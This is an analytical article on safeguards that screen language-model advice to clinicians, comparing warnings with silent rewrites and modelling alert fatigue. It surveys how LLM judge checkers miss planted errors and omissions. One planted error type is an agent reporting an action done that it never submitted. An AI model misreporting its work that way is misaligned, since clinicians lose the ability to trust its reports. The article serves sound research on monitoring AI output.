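# Warning about or rewriting language-model advice to clinicians, and the problem of alert fatigue

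## Where a safeguard sits and what it can do

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice, reminders or alerts about a particular patient. For decades most of it ran on fixed rules. When a doctor ordered a drug, the software compared the order with the patient's allergies and other medicines, and displayed a message if a rule matched. With a large language model, a clinician instead describes the patient in ordinary sentences and the model generates a paragraph or a page of advice, which reads well even where it is wrong. Researchers have therefore designed safeguards, components that inspect a model's answer before the clinician sees it. A safeguard can pass the answer on unchanged, attach a warning, revise the text or withhold it. The main difficulty is choosing between warning and revising, because clinicians ignore a large share of the warnings they get, but a program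 that rewrites answers can spoil good advice without anyone noticing.

Clinicians in the United States have taken up these models quickly. OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions, grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, which summarizes a study of about 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, and many fell outside the clinician's own specialty, where a mistake is presumably harder to spot. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched and interviewed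 12 clinicians as they worked through difficult cases. With an ordinary chat window, the clinicians mostly looked things up. They scanned the answer, picked out one confirming cue and moved on. The sample is small, but this habit matters for any safeguard that relies on the clinician reading what it adds.

### From the question to the screen

The clinician types a question, sometimes attaching the patient's record, and the model drafts an answer. A part of the safeguard called the checker then judges whether the draft contains a hazard, which is anything included or left out that could harm the patient if the clinician acted on the answer. The safeguard then acts on that judgment.

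A single case can illustrate all the possible actions. A 74-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has a urinary infection. Her doctor asks a model which antibiotic to prescribe, and it recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common combination of two antibacterial drugs. This advice would be reasonable for many patients but is dangerous for her, probably for two reasons given in the overview *Warfarin and Antibiotics*. The combination disrupts gut bacteria that produce vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting, and it inhibits an enzyme that breaks down warfarin. The overview cites a study by Fischer and colleagues of older patients on long-term warfarin. The odds of having been prescribed the combination in the previous two weeks were 3.84 times as high among patients admitted to hospital with upper gut bleeding as among comparison patients (95% confidence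 interval 2.33 to 6.33).

The hazard therefore lies in the combination of the answer and the patient, and a checker can find it only if its input includes the warfarin. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) makes such context part of the task definition. Its checker takes the model's answer, the available context (the question, the patient's history, any reports) and the criteria to apply, and returns a verdict of Safe or Unsafe with a reason. The same drug recommendation can get different verdicts for patients on different medicines. If information is missing and a serious concern remains open, the verdict is Unsafe. This rule is cautious, but it means that an incomplete medication list can be enough to trigger a flag on sound advice. The system is also trained to locate the problem, so that it can mark the faulty sentence or the place where a missing warning belongs. A safeguard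 needs that location to highlight or repair the advice.

Checkers differ in what they receive and how they reach a verdict. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), a language model receives the patient's message, the drafted reply and data from the health record. It first checks whether the draft contains an error, then categorizes any error it finds. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), which covers mental-health chatbots, clinicians write the rules, and anyone can recompute each decision from a named rule and sixteen facts about the case. The paper does not claim that this always gives safer verdicts, but it lets a person who disagrees with a verdict find the fact or rule responsible. That would also help a doctor decide whether to believe a warning.

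Some designs use a filter to screen the question before it reaches the model. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested filters of this sort, which answer a suspicious question with a standard refusal instead of passing it on. They would not protect the woman on warfarin, because her doctor's question is harmless and the danger first appears in the answer.

### What the doctor sees

If the safeguard passes the answer, the doctor reads the recommendation as the model wrote it. The drug interaction is then caught only if she remembers it or a later check, such as the pharmacist's, finds it.

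If the safeguard warns, the clinician reads the same recommendation with a message attached, for instance that the patient takes warfarin and that the antibiotic raises the risk of serious bleeding. A passive alert sits beside the text or highlights the sentence, and she can carry on without looking at it. An interruptive alert opens a window that she has to acknowledge before she can continue, so she will at least see it, but each one requires a click and breaks her train of thought. She cannot dismiss a hard stop at all, or can do so only by a special procedure. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of a call to a pharmacist or specialist. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* notes that in a trial on this same pair of drugs, an alert that came close to a hard stop led to clinically important delays in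 treatment. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, want mandatory pauses only for high-risk decisions and passive cues for the rest.

Papers use these terms differently, so anyone comparing results has to check what each alert required the clinician to do. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* calls an alert passive if the prescriber can move on without responding, and a hard stop otherwise. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* uses "passive" for alerts that require acknowledgment, which are interruptive in the sense given above.

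Revising changes the recommendation itself. The safeguard might replace the antibiotic with nitrofurantoin, one of the drugs that British general practices prescribe for urinary infections in people over 65 (Crellin, Mansfield and colleagues, 2018, *Trimethoprim use for urinary tract infection and risk of adverse outcomes*). Or it might keep the original drug and add a sentence about extra clotting tests. With a visible revision, the doctor sees the new text, the old text struck through and a short reason. With a silent revision, she sees only the new text. The appeal of a silent revision is that she doesn't have to do anything extra, but she never learns that there was a conflict and can't go back to the original. A visible revision gives her that information, but she has to read it, so it resembles a passive warning with a safer default. *CareGuardAI* (2026), which describes a system for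 answering patients, shows how much a revision can alter. The system's safeguard scores each answer on two scales of risk and releases, refines or blocks it. One user wrote that constant thirst made them suspect diabetes. The first answer said that type 2 diabetes was most likely and told the user to start checking their blood sugar. The refined answer said that thirst can have several causes, such as dehydration. It removed the unfounded diagnosis, but also the advice to test.

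Withholding replaces the answer with a refusal or a referral, such as a message that the system cannot advise on this case and the doctor should ask a pharmacist. The doctor does not see the bad recommendation, but she also loses whatever was right in the answer, perhaps the length of treatment or the advice to send a urine sample. She has to find help elsewhere. With a referral she at least knows where to look, whereas the input filters in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* return only a refusal, with no clinical guidance.

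Suppose a laboratory result, which the safeguard never received, shows that the bacterium is resistant to nitrofurantoin and the other usual drugs. The doctor has decided to use trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and test the patient's clotting every few days. A warning delays her briefly, and she goes ahead with her plan. A silent revision leaves her with a recommendation for a drug that will not work and no sign that the model first suggested another. Warning and silent revision therefore have different effects when the safeguard is wrong, as well as when it is right.

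### Overrides, fatigue and misplaced trust

The doctor overrides the warning when she goes ahead despite it. According to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, reviews have found that clinicians override 49 to 96% of alerts. An override may be clinically right, as hers is, or wrong. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating overrides as a synonym for inattention or unsafe care, since the message may be a duplicate or the patient a known exception. A high override rate can mean either that clinicians have stopped reading alerts or that they read them and find most of them irrelevant.

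Alert fatigue is a declining response to alerts as their number or repetition grows. Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Some think clinicians have more information than they have time to process, while others think repeated exposure to one type of alert desensitizes them to it. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) quotes the second explanation and adds that the effect can spread to other types of alert. If so, a safeguard that flags trivial matters could make clinicians less responsive to the warnings that hospital software already gives.

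In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with an operational definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. They propose identifying fatigue by a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. By that standard, an override rate measured at a single point in time cannot establish fatigue.

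Automation bias is the opposite failing, accepting automated advice with too little scrutiny. A doctor can do both at once, trusting the model's fluent recommendation too much and the pop-up above it too little. When a safeguard usually warns of problems, doctors can also take the absence of a warning as reassurance. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to give an alert than when they worked without alerts.

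"Error of commission" and "error of omission" also have two uses. In an answer, an error of commission is harmful advice given (the antibiotic for the woman on warfarin), and an error of omission is necessary advice left out (the right antibiotic, but no mention of a clotting test she needs). Writers on automation bias apply the same terms to the clinician. In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, commission means following incorrect advice, and omission means failing to act because there was no prompt. The two uses often coincide, because an answer that omits a necessary step can lead the clinician to omit it too.

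### Counting right and wrong warnings

Three figures describe how well a checker works. Suppose that it inspects 1,000 answers, of which 50 contain a hazard. The numbers are invented.

| | Hazard present | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags the answer | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Checker does not flag it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of hazardous answers that the checker flags, is 80% (40 of 50). The false-positive rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags, is 10% (95 of 950). Positive predictive value, the share of flags that point to a real hazard, is about 30% (40 of 135). A doctor experiences only the last of these rates. About seven in ten of the warnings she sees are false, even though the checker flags only one harmless answer in ten.

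Positive predictive value also depends on how often hazards occur. If the model improves until only 10 answers in 1,000 are hazardous, the same checker gives 8 correct flags and 99 false ones, and the value drops to about 7%. As the model improves, each warning is therefore less likely to be correct, unless the checker improves too. If the safeguard revises answers instead of warning about them, it will rewrite 99 that had nothing wrong with them.

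The term "false alarm rate" needs care for the same reason. Ray and colleagues found that the term may mean false alerts as a share of all alerts or as a share of all harmless cases. For the checker in the table, the first definition gives 70% and the second gives 10%.

### Checking the model and checking the clinician

A doctor could see the same warning, word for word, in two different arrangements. In the first, she asks for advice, the model proposes an antibiotic, and a safeguard checks the proposal. In the second, she chooses the antibiotic herself and enters the order, which software then checks against the patient's other medicines. That software may use a table of drug interactions or a language model. Pan and colleagues list flagging medication interactions among the tasks a model could do under a clinician's supervision.

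An alert on an order warns a doctor that a decision she has already made may be wrong, though she may have information that the software lacks. When the alert is on a model's answer, it applies to a draft that nobody has yet adopted. She has less reason to defend the draft, but she may also have thought less about the case, having asked the model to save herself the work. Software that silently changed a doctor's order would be prescribing in her name, but a safeguard that changes a model's draft overrules no one, so silent revision is at least a serious option.

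Most of what researchers know about ignored alerts comes from the older, rule-based form of the second arrangement. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), says that much of the literature derives from alerts on drug interactions and doses in ordering and decision-support systems. The general lesson that irrelevant warnings make readers less attentive probably applies to warnings on model answers too, because the readers are the same busy people and neither account of fatigue depends on what kind of program produced the message. The override percentages do not carry over, because they describe doctors' responses to rule-based alerts about their own orders. Many rule-based systems issue an alert whenever two entries match, and Légat and colleagues trace much of the overriding to that lack of specificity. A checker that weighs the patient's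 circumstances might raise fewer false alarms. Its warnings would also concern a page of prose, where the hazard can be a missing sentence, and would reach someone who had asked for the advice.

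## A worked model of when rewriting beats warning

A short calculation can show when warning does more good and when rewriting does. The result depends on how often the language model's answers are hazardous and on how well the checker, the reviser and the clinician perform. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed an expected-value analysis of this kind for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The analysis weighs the misses and false alarms of each by how serious they are and by how often failures occur. It can also compare one form of automation with another.

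This calculation counts accepted hazards, which are hazards in the displayed answer that the clinician fails to catch. An accepted hazard may not injure anyone. The values are illustrative, and a hospital would have to replace them with its own.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of answers that contain a hazard | 8% or 1% |
| s | Checker's sensitivity | 0.9 |
| f | Checker's false-positive rate | 0.1 |
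| u | Chance that the clinician catches a hazard unaided | 0.4 |
| a | Chance that the clinician catches it when warned | 0.6 |
| r | Chance that revision removes a hazard | 0.8 |
| n | Chance that revising a sound answer creates a hazard | 0.1 |

Two of these values are close to figures from practice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physicians' review of 1,469 answers that a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o gave in Kenyan clinics in 2024. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 answers (7.8%), and the clinicians did not act on 48 of those (42%). Newer language models probably make such errors less often, so this section also includes a case with a 1% rate of harmful recommendations.

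### The three formulas

| Design | Hazards accepted, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | p(1 − u) |
| Warn | p(1 − s)(1 − u) + ps(1 − a) |
| Revise | p(1 − s)(1 − u) + ps(1 − r)(1 − u) + (1 − p)fn(1 − u) |

With no safeguard, a share *p* of answers is hazardous and the clinician lets through a share 1 − *u* of them.

In a warning system, the checker flags some hazards and misses the rest. The clinician gets no help with the missed hazards and accepts a share 1 − u of them, which gives the term p(1 − s)(1 − u). She reads warnings about the flagged hazards but still accepts a share 1 − a of them, which gives the term ps(1 − a).

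The formula for revision has the same term for missed hazards. The next term covers flagged hazards that the rewrite fails to remove and the clinician then fails to notice. The last term has no counterpart under warning. It multiplies the share of sound answers, 1 − *p*, by the fraction of them that the checker wrongly flags, the fraction of those in which rewriting introduces a hazard, and the fraction of the new hazards that the clinician accepts. The formula assumes silent revision. If the clinician could see what had changed, she would have another chance to reject a bad rewrite.

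| Hazards accepted per 1,000 answers | p = 8% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 48.0 | 6.0 |
| Warn | 33.6 | 4.2 |
| Revise | 19.0 | 7.6 |

If 8% of answers are hazardous, 1,000 answers include 80 hazards. The checker flags 72 and misses 8, and clinicians accept 4.8 of the missed hazards whether the system warns or rewrites. With warnings, they also accept 28.8 of the 72 flagged hazards. With rewriting, 14.4 of the 72 remain, and clinicians accept 8.6 of them. Rewriting also introduces 9.2 new hazards into sound answers, and clinicians accept 5.5 of those.

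At 1%, revision is worse than having no safeguard. It prevents only an eighth as many accepted hazards as at 8%, because there are an eighth as many to remove. The damage to sound answers rises slightly, from 5.5 to 5.9, because almost all answers were already sound at 8%. The safeguard introduces nearly four in five of the hazards accepted at the 1% rate. At 8%, it introduces 29% of them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports a similar share for a system that checks and corrects cardiology answers, in which correction introduced 35% of the genuine errors left in the final answers.

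### Where the lines cross

Revision prevents psr(1 − u) accepted hazards and causes (1 − p)fn(1 − u). It breaks even with no safeguard where the two are equal. The factor 1 − *u* cancels, since the clinician's unaided skill filters old and new hazards alike, and this leaves

p/(1 − p) = fn/(sr) = 0.01/0.72 = 0.0139,

or *p* of about 1.4%. For the comparison with warning, the term for missed hazards drops out of both sides:

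ps(1 − a) = ps(1 − r)(1 − u) + (1 − p)fn(1 − u).

Rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = fn(1 − u) / (s[(1 − a) − (1 − r)(1 − u)]) = 0.006/0.252 = 0.0238,

or *p* of about 2.3%. Between 1.4% and 2.3%, revision is better than nothing but warning is better still. Both break-even points move almost in proportion to the checker's false-positive rate, so halving *f* brings them down to about 0.7% and 1.2%.

Revision can beat warning only if the square bracket is positive, which requires *r* to exceed (a − u)/(1 − u), or one third here. A warning already stops the clinician from accepting a third of the flagged hazards they would otherwise accept, so a reviser that removes less than a third cannot do better, however common hazards are.

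The value of 0.8 for *r* may be too high. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested two correction methods with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets of general questions. The first method corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones, and the second corrected 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. With those rates in place of *r* and *n*, revision beats warning only when hazards exceed about 10% for the first method and 3.5% for the second. The questions were not clinical, but the sensitivity to *r* would be the same in a hospital.

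*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) applies almost the same arithmetic to language models that revise their own answers without outside information. The change in accuracy equals the initial error rate times the share of errors repaired, minus the initial accuracy times the share of right answers spoiled. Two of the study's 29 models show the effect of the base rate. Llama-3.1-8B, on school arithmetic problems, and Llama-3.1-70B, on yes-or-no reading questions, each repaired 35.0% of their wrong answers. The smaller model spoiled 19.1% of its right answers but still gained 25.5 percentage points in accuracy, while the larger one spoiled only 5.4% but lost 1.1 points. The larger model had started with about 89% of its answers right, against 17% for the smaller one, so it had far more right answers to spoil and far fewer wrong ones to repair. In *MatSciBench* (2025),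 a test of reasoning in materials science, self-correction also did more harm where questions were easier, lowering accuracy by 2.6% on easy questions and by 1.1% on hard ones.

### Adding alert fatigue

The model has so far assumed that a warned clinician catches 60% of hazards however often the warnings are wrong, which is hard to believe at a low base rate. Positive predictive value falls from 44% when *p* is 8% (72 true flags and 92 false ones per 1,000 answers) to 8% when *p* is 1% (9 true and 99 false). *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* recommends reporting this value, or the number of alerts that staff must work through to find one real case, because sensitivity and specificity don't show this burden. Here, the number of alerts per real case rises from a little over two to twelve as *p* falls. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm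 Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, described the same effect of a low base rate on collision warnings for drivers. For prescribing alerts, the review *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* found positive predictive values of 20 to 40% and suggests that low values may tire doctors enough to cancel the benefit of a correct alert.

A simple way to include fatigue is to let *a* fall towards *u* in a straight line as positive predictive value falls:

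a = u + k × (positive predictive value).

Setting *k* at 0.46 keeps *a* at 0.6 when the hazard rate is 8%. At a rate of 1%, *a* drops to 0.44 and clinicians accept 5.7 hazards per 1,000 answers instead of 4.2, so the warnings prevent only 0.3 accepted hazards per 1,000 answers instead of 1.8. People's real response to unreliable alarms may well not be linear, but any rule that lowers *a* as false alarms accumulate will also make the warnings less effective.

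Alert fatigue lowers the hazard rate above which revising beats warning from 2.3% to about 1.5%. That threshold cannot fall below 1.4%, because even if clinicians ignored every warning, revision would still have to beat having no safeguard. Ignored warnings therefore justify revising only when hazards are common enough for revision to do net good. If hazards are rarer, the remedy is a more specific checker or fewer warnings.

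### Two costs the formulas leave out

The formula for warning counts no harm from a false warning, but a clinician may respond to one by dropping good advice. Suppose she does so after one false warning in twenty. At a hazard rate of 1%, she discards about 5 sound answers per 1,000, while the warnings prevent 1.8 accepted hazards (ignoring fatigue). Warning then does net good only if losing a sound answer is less than about 36% as bad as accepting a hazard. That will often be true, because she may know another suitable antibiotic. At a hazard rate of 8%, she discards 4.6 sound answers and avoids 14.4 hazards, a much better ratio. Revision can also do harm that the model doesn't count, since a needless rewrite can remove something useful without creating a hazard.

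The formulas also assume that clinicians read unflagged answers as carefully as they would with no safeguard, which the earlier experiment on automation bias in prescribing makes doubtful. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) also reports that clinicians paid attention to the absence of an alert. When an early version of a tool displayed nothing for a satisfactory note, they waited in case an alert was still on its way.

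Suppose that a safeguard makes clinicians less vigilant, so that *u* falls to 0.2 whenever no flag appears. With warning, this affects only the few hazards that the checker misses, and accepted hazards rise from 33.6 to 35.2 per 1,000 at the higher base rate and from 4.2 to 4.4 at the lower. The increase is larger with silent revision, because the clinician never sees a flag. Accepted hazards rise from 19.0 to 25.3 at the higher base rate and from 7.6 to 10.2 at the lower. Revision now needs a hazard rate of about 2.1% to beat no safeguard and about 3.6% to beat warning, so reduced vigilance offsets some of the advantage that revision gains from alert fatigue.

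### Setting the checker's threshold

Many checkers can produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the safeguard acts. Medicine has an old method for decisions of this type. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. In the notation of Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* the net harm of treating one who does not. If *q* is the probability of disease, treatment is worthwhile when *qB* exceeds (1 − *q*)*H*, which means when

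q > H/(H + B) = 1/(1 + B/H).

Let *q* be the probability that an answer contains a hazard. Revising a hazardous answer prevents r(1 − u) = 0.48 accepted hazards on average, and revising a sound one causes n(1 − u) = 0.06. Revision therefore reduces accepted hazards on average when *q* exceeds 0.06/0.54, or 11%. A flag that is right 44% of the time is well above this threshold, while one that is right 8% of the time is below it. The threshold is equivalent to the 1.4% break-even hazard rate, at which the checker's positive predictive value is 11%. By the same reasoning, the threshold for revising instead of warning is 18%, so revision can be better even when an answer is probably sound. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) illustrates the general point with a bank that refuses a large card payment although the payment is most likely legitimate.

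If false warnings also do a little harm, a safeguard can use all three responses. Suppose again that the discard rate is one in twenty, and that each discarded sound answer counts as a fifth of an accepted hazard. The safeguard should then pass answers with a hazard probability below about 5%, warn between 5% and 15%, and revise above 15%. Pauker and Kassirer's scheme has the same form. Clinicians withhold treatment when disease is improbable, test at intermediate probabilities, and treat when disease is probable. A warning corresponds to the test because it prompts the clinician to look further.

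These thresholds work only if the scores are true probabilities for the answers that clinicians actually receive. Developers often test a checker on a set with many planted errors. If half of the answers in such a set are faulty, the checker in this example is right 90% of the time when it flags an answer, about twice as often as at a hazard rate of 8%. Elkan gives a formula for converting a score from one base rate to another, which assumes that only the base rate has changed and that faulty and sound answers each look the same as before.

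The base rate also affects how strict the checker should be. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, give the standard rule. Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate, and it is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false positives brings at least (H/B) × (1 − p)/p points of sensitivity. For revision in this example, the required gain is 1.4 points at a hazard rate of 8% and 12 points at 1%. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that base rates and the harms of errors affect such problems only through one combined ratio, so halving the ratio of hazards to sound answers should move the threshold just as far as halving the harm of each miss.

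In practice, a team may set the threshold through the wording of a prompt. The developers of the tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* did this by giving the language model explanations and examples of what deserved a red alert. A prompt could also state how serious each kind of error is, but Liu and colleagues give reason to doubt that this works. They had four open-weight language models classify 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes, and told the models how serious a missed case was compared with a false alarm, with ratios from 20:1 to 1:20. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording gave answers that shifted in the right direction, and in the right order, as each kind of error became more serious. The models were fairly old, and newer ones may do better. For simpler classifiers, Elkan advises obtaining a probability first and then weighing the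 two kinds of error in a separate, explicit step, which avoids this problem.

Some teams start from the number of alerts that staff can handle. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* shows that this can leave many cases undetected. With alarms on about 10% of treatments for each symptom, nausea alarms had a positive predictive value of 28.5% against a base rate of 9.2%, but caught only 34.5% of cases. When the researchers capped alarms for all symptoms together at 10% and applied a single risk threshold, the system gave no nausea alarms. A safeguard with one threshold for every kind of hazard could likewise give no warnings about the rarer kinds. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for supervising clinical AI systems, sets its thresholds according to urgency. It allows fewer misses in urgent cases and fewer false alarms in routine ones, where it favors revising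 an answer over blocking it.

### How far the assumptions hold

The formulas treat errors by the checker, the reviser and the clinician as independent, but a subtle hazard is probably hard for all three. If the clinician caught only one in ten of the hazards that the checker misses, but still caught 40% overall, the totals at the 8% hazard rate would rise to 36.0 for warning and 20.9 for revision. Both safeguards would help less, but revision would still have the lower total.

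Dependence between the checker and the reviser is more serious. When a sound answer is falsely flagged as wrong, the reviser may find an error that isn't there. In *MatSciBench*, 69.6% of the cases in which self-correction ruined a right answer began with the model identifying a nonexistent problem. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) traced such reversals to the cue that the earlier answer was wrong. Without that cue, neither of two models abandoned a right answer when its reasoning was criticized, though the test used only 20 right answers per model. Error rates from studies in which a model reviews its own work could therefore underestimate *n*. Doubling *n* to 0.2 raises the break-even points to 2.7% and 4.5%.

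Hazards are not equally severe. Of the 115 harmful answers that Agweyu and colleagues describe, 37 raised major safety concerns and 78 minor ones. In the same proportions, 80 hazards would include about 26 major ones. If the 8 that the checker misses were all major, it would miss almost a third of the serious hazards even though its overall sensitivity was 90%. The hazards that revision creates may also differ in kind from those it removes. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the five language models it tested recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did. A needless clinic visit is usually less serious than a missed bleed. If created hazards are half as serious as the originals, revision beats no safeguard above 0.7%, and if they are twice as serious, above 2.7%. Such weights would count severity twice if the checker's definition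 of a hazard already includes it. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the harm.

*u* varies between clinicians and depends on what counts as catching a hazard. In the Kenyan records, clinicians fully adopted 25 of the 115 harmful recommendations and partly adopted 42, so *u* is 42% if partial adoption counts as acceptance and 78% if it does not. This choice does not affect whether revision beats no safeguard, because *u* cancels there, but it does affect the comparison with warning. With *a* held at 0.6, revision overtakes warning at 3.6% if *u* is 0.2 and at 1.8% if *u* is 0.5. Warnings add most where clinicians miss many hazards unaided but respond when told. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* shows how much this baseline can matter in alerts for end-of-life care. Once the researchers allowed for what clinicians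 already did routinely, only two of their prediction models could improve on usual care at a manageable number of alerts.

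## How well automated checkers find dangerous advice

The checker in the worked model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. In bench tests, which run a checker on stored or constructed cases outside the clinic, some checkers do about that well on some hazards and others do far worse. Most of the tested checkers are themselves language models instructed to look for faults, and papers often call them judges.

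### Comparing a draft with earlier replies

At Stanford Health Care, a language model drafts replies to messages that patients send through an online portal, and clinicians edit or discard the drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* describes a checker for these drafts, Retrieval-Augmented Error Checking (RAEC). Its developers first listed possible errors. Physicians and researchers wrote 37 error codes, and a language model applied them to 1,000 real messages and proposed 13 more. A physician then reorganized the list and split codes that were too broad. The final list has 59 codes in five domains: clinical reasoning, communication quality and readability, accessibility, bias and stigmatization, and privacy and security. One code covers failure to pass on an urgent problem, and another covers data from the wrong patient's chart.

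When a new draft arrives, the software converts the patient's message into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then searches an archive of about 147,000 earlier exchanges, narrows it by physician, department and specialty, and picks up to five exchanges whose patient messages are closest to the new one. A language model receives these exchanges along with the new message, the draft and the patient's data. If the model finds an error, in a second stage it chooses from the list of codes and gives a confidence score and a reason.

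The old replies show the model how the clinic usually handles requests. For instance, if a clinic sends every request for a repeat prescription to its pharmacist, the model could not learn from the draft alone that the request should go there. A physician who reviewed 56 of these searches found the examples helpful in 86% of them. The model presumably also picks up any bad practices in the old replies.

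The developers ran the checker with and without the retrieved examples on 100 messages and compared the results with one physician's labels.

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Messages given exactly the physician's error codes | 33% | 50% |
| Sensitivity, individual error codes | 29% | 58% |
| Positive predictive value, individual error codes | 23% | 44% |
| Sensitivity, broad domains | 58% | 64% |
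| Positive predictive value, broad domains | 47% | 59% |

Retrieval improved both sensitivity and positive predictive value, which changing the threshold rarely does. Even so, more than half of the errors the checker reported were not on the physician's list. The physician found an error in 57 messages, but the checker with retrieval flagged only 36, so it missed at least 21 faulty drafts. It often missed violations of the clinic's workflow rules, some of which staff had probably never written down, and it reported communication problems twice as often as the physician did. Another physician might have labeled some messages differently. On a larger set of 1,570 messages, retrieval reduced flagged drafts from 350 to 307, so about one draft in five would still carry a warning.

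### Planted errors in orders

Researchers can avoid relying on a physician's labels by planting the errors themselves. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) started with 193 correct sequences of actions in a simulated health record, such as looking up a patient's magnesium level and ordering a replacement dose. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of eight types, each with one planted error. Six open-weight language models judged the correct and faulty versions separately.

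The checkers' accuracy depended most on the information they received. Checkers given only the task and the final answer could not tell faulty sequences from correct ones, and they flagged 56% of the correct ones. When they also received the actions, the record's responses and the acting model's reasoning, they flagged 6% of the correct sequences, and the share of faulty sequences they flagged was 75 percentage points higher.

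| Planted error | Cases | Flagged, average of six checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Unit changed, number kept | 60 | 99% |
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% |
| Action reported as done but never submitted | 60 | 80% |
| Order placed or left out against the laboratory result | 60 | 78% |
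| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 49% |

The figure for skipped laboratory checks overstates how well the checkers performed. Their discrimination on these errors was at most 74 points, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct versions. Misreported values were the hardest errors to detect. In a review of 40 verdicts that had wrongly passed a case as safe, nine explanations mentioned that the value contradicted the record. A better search for contradictions would not have helped in those nine cases, because the checker had found the contradiction and still passed the case.

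MedGemma 27B, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five checkers missed none. Pooling the six models' verdicts raised discrimination only from 81 points for the best single model to 85, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Adding a rule-based program helped more. The program caught every skipped laboratory check but no wrong codes, and combined with a majority vote of the models, it caught 97% of the planted errors. Performance in real use would probably be lower, since each test case contained a single known error and the rules suited the tasks. Ghafouri also calculates that if 1% of cases were faulty, only a quarter of the best model's warnings would be correct, because of the base-rate effect shown in the worked model.

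### Missing advice

Much of the danger in a model's advice comes from what it leaves out. *dont ignore omissions* (Reiter, 2026) reports a study by Wu and colleagues in which language models gave advice on 100 real medical cases. In 23% of the cases the models gave responses that could cause serious harm, and 76% of these were omissions. Omissions are also the main fault in clinical notes that language models write from recorded consultations. *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation* found omission rates of 8.5% to 24.0% across eight systems.

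*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which Ghafouri cites, measured how well checkers find omissions in such notes. The researchers listed the facts established in each consultation and corrected the note until it matched the list. They then made faulty copies, removing one fact from 293 and adding or altering content in 202. They tested eight versions of a checker built on one language model. The versions differed in whether the instructions mentioned missing information, whether the checker gave a verdict or a score, and whether it ran once or eight times.

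When a note had added or altered content, the checkers rated it below the correct version of the same note in 79 to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, they did so in 50 to 63% of pairs, where 50% is chance. A clinician would have only one note, without a correct version for comparison, and the checkers were no use in that situation. The checker version that caught the most omissions flagged 42% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of complete notes.

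According to Fox and colleagues, omissions are harder to find than false statements because they leave the checker no text to quote or compare with the transcript. The checker must first identify everything the note should contain. Earlier research on language models outside medicine suggests a further cause. The models' attention mechanism relates parts of an input to one another, and it has nothing to connect to where text is missing. In those experiments, marking each gap with a placeholder recovered much of the lost accuracy, but a safeguard can't do this because it would first have to locate the gaps.

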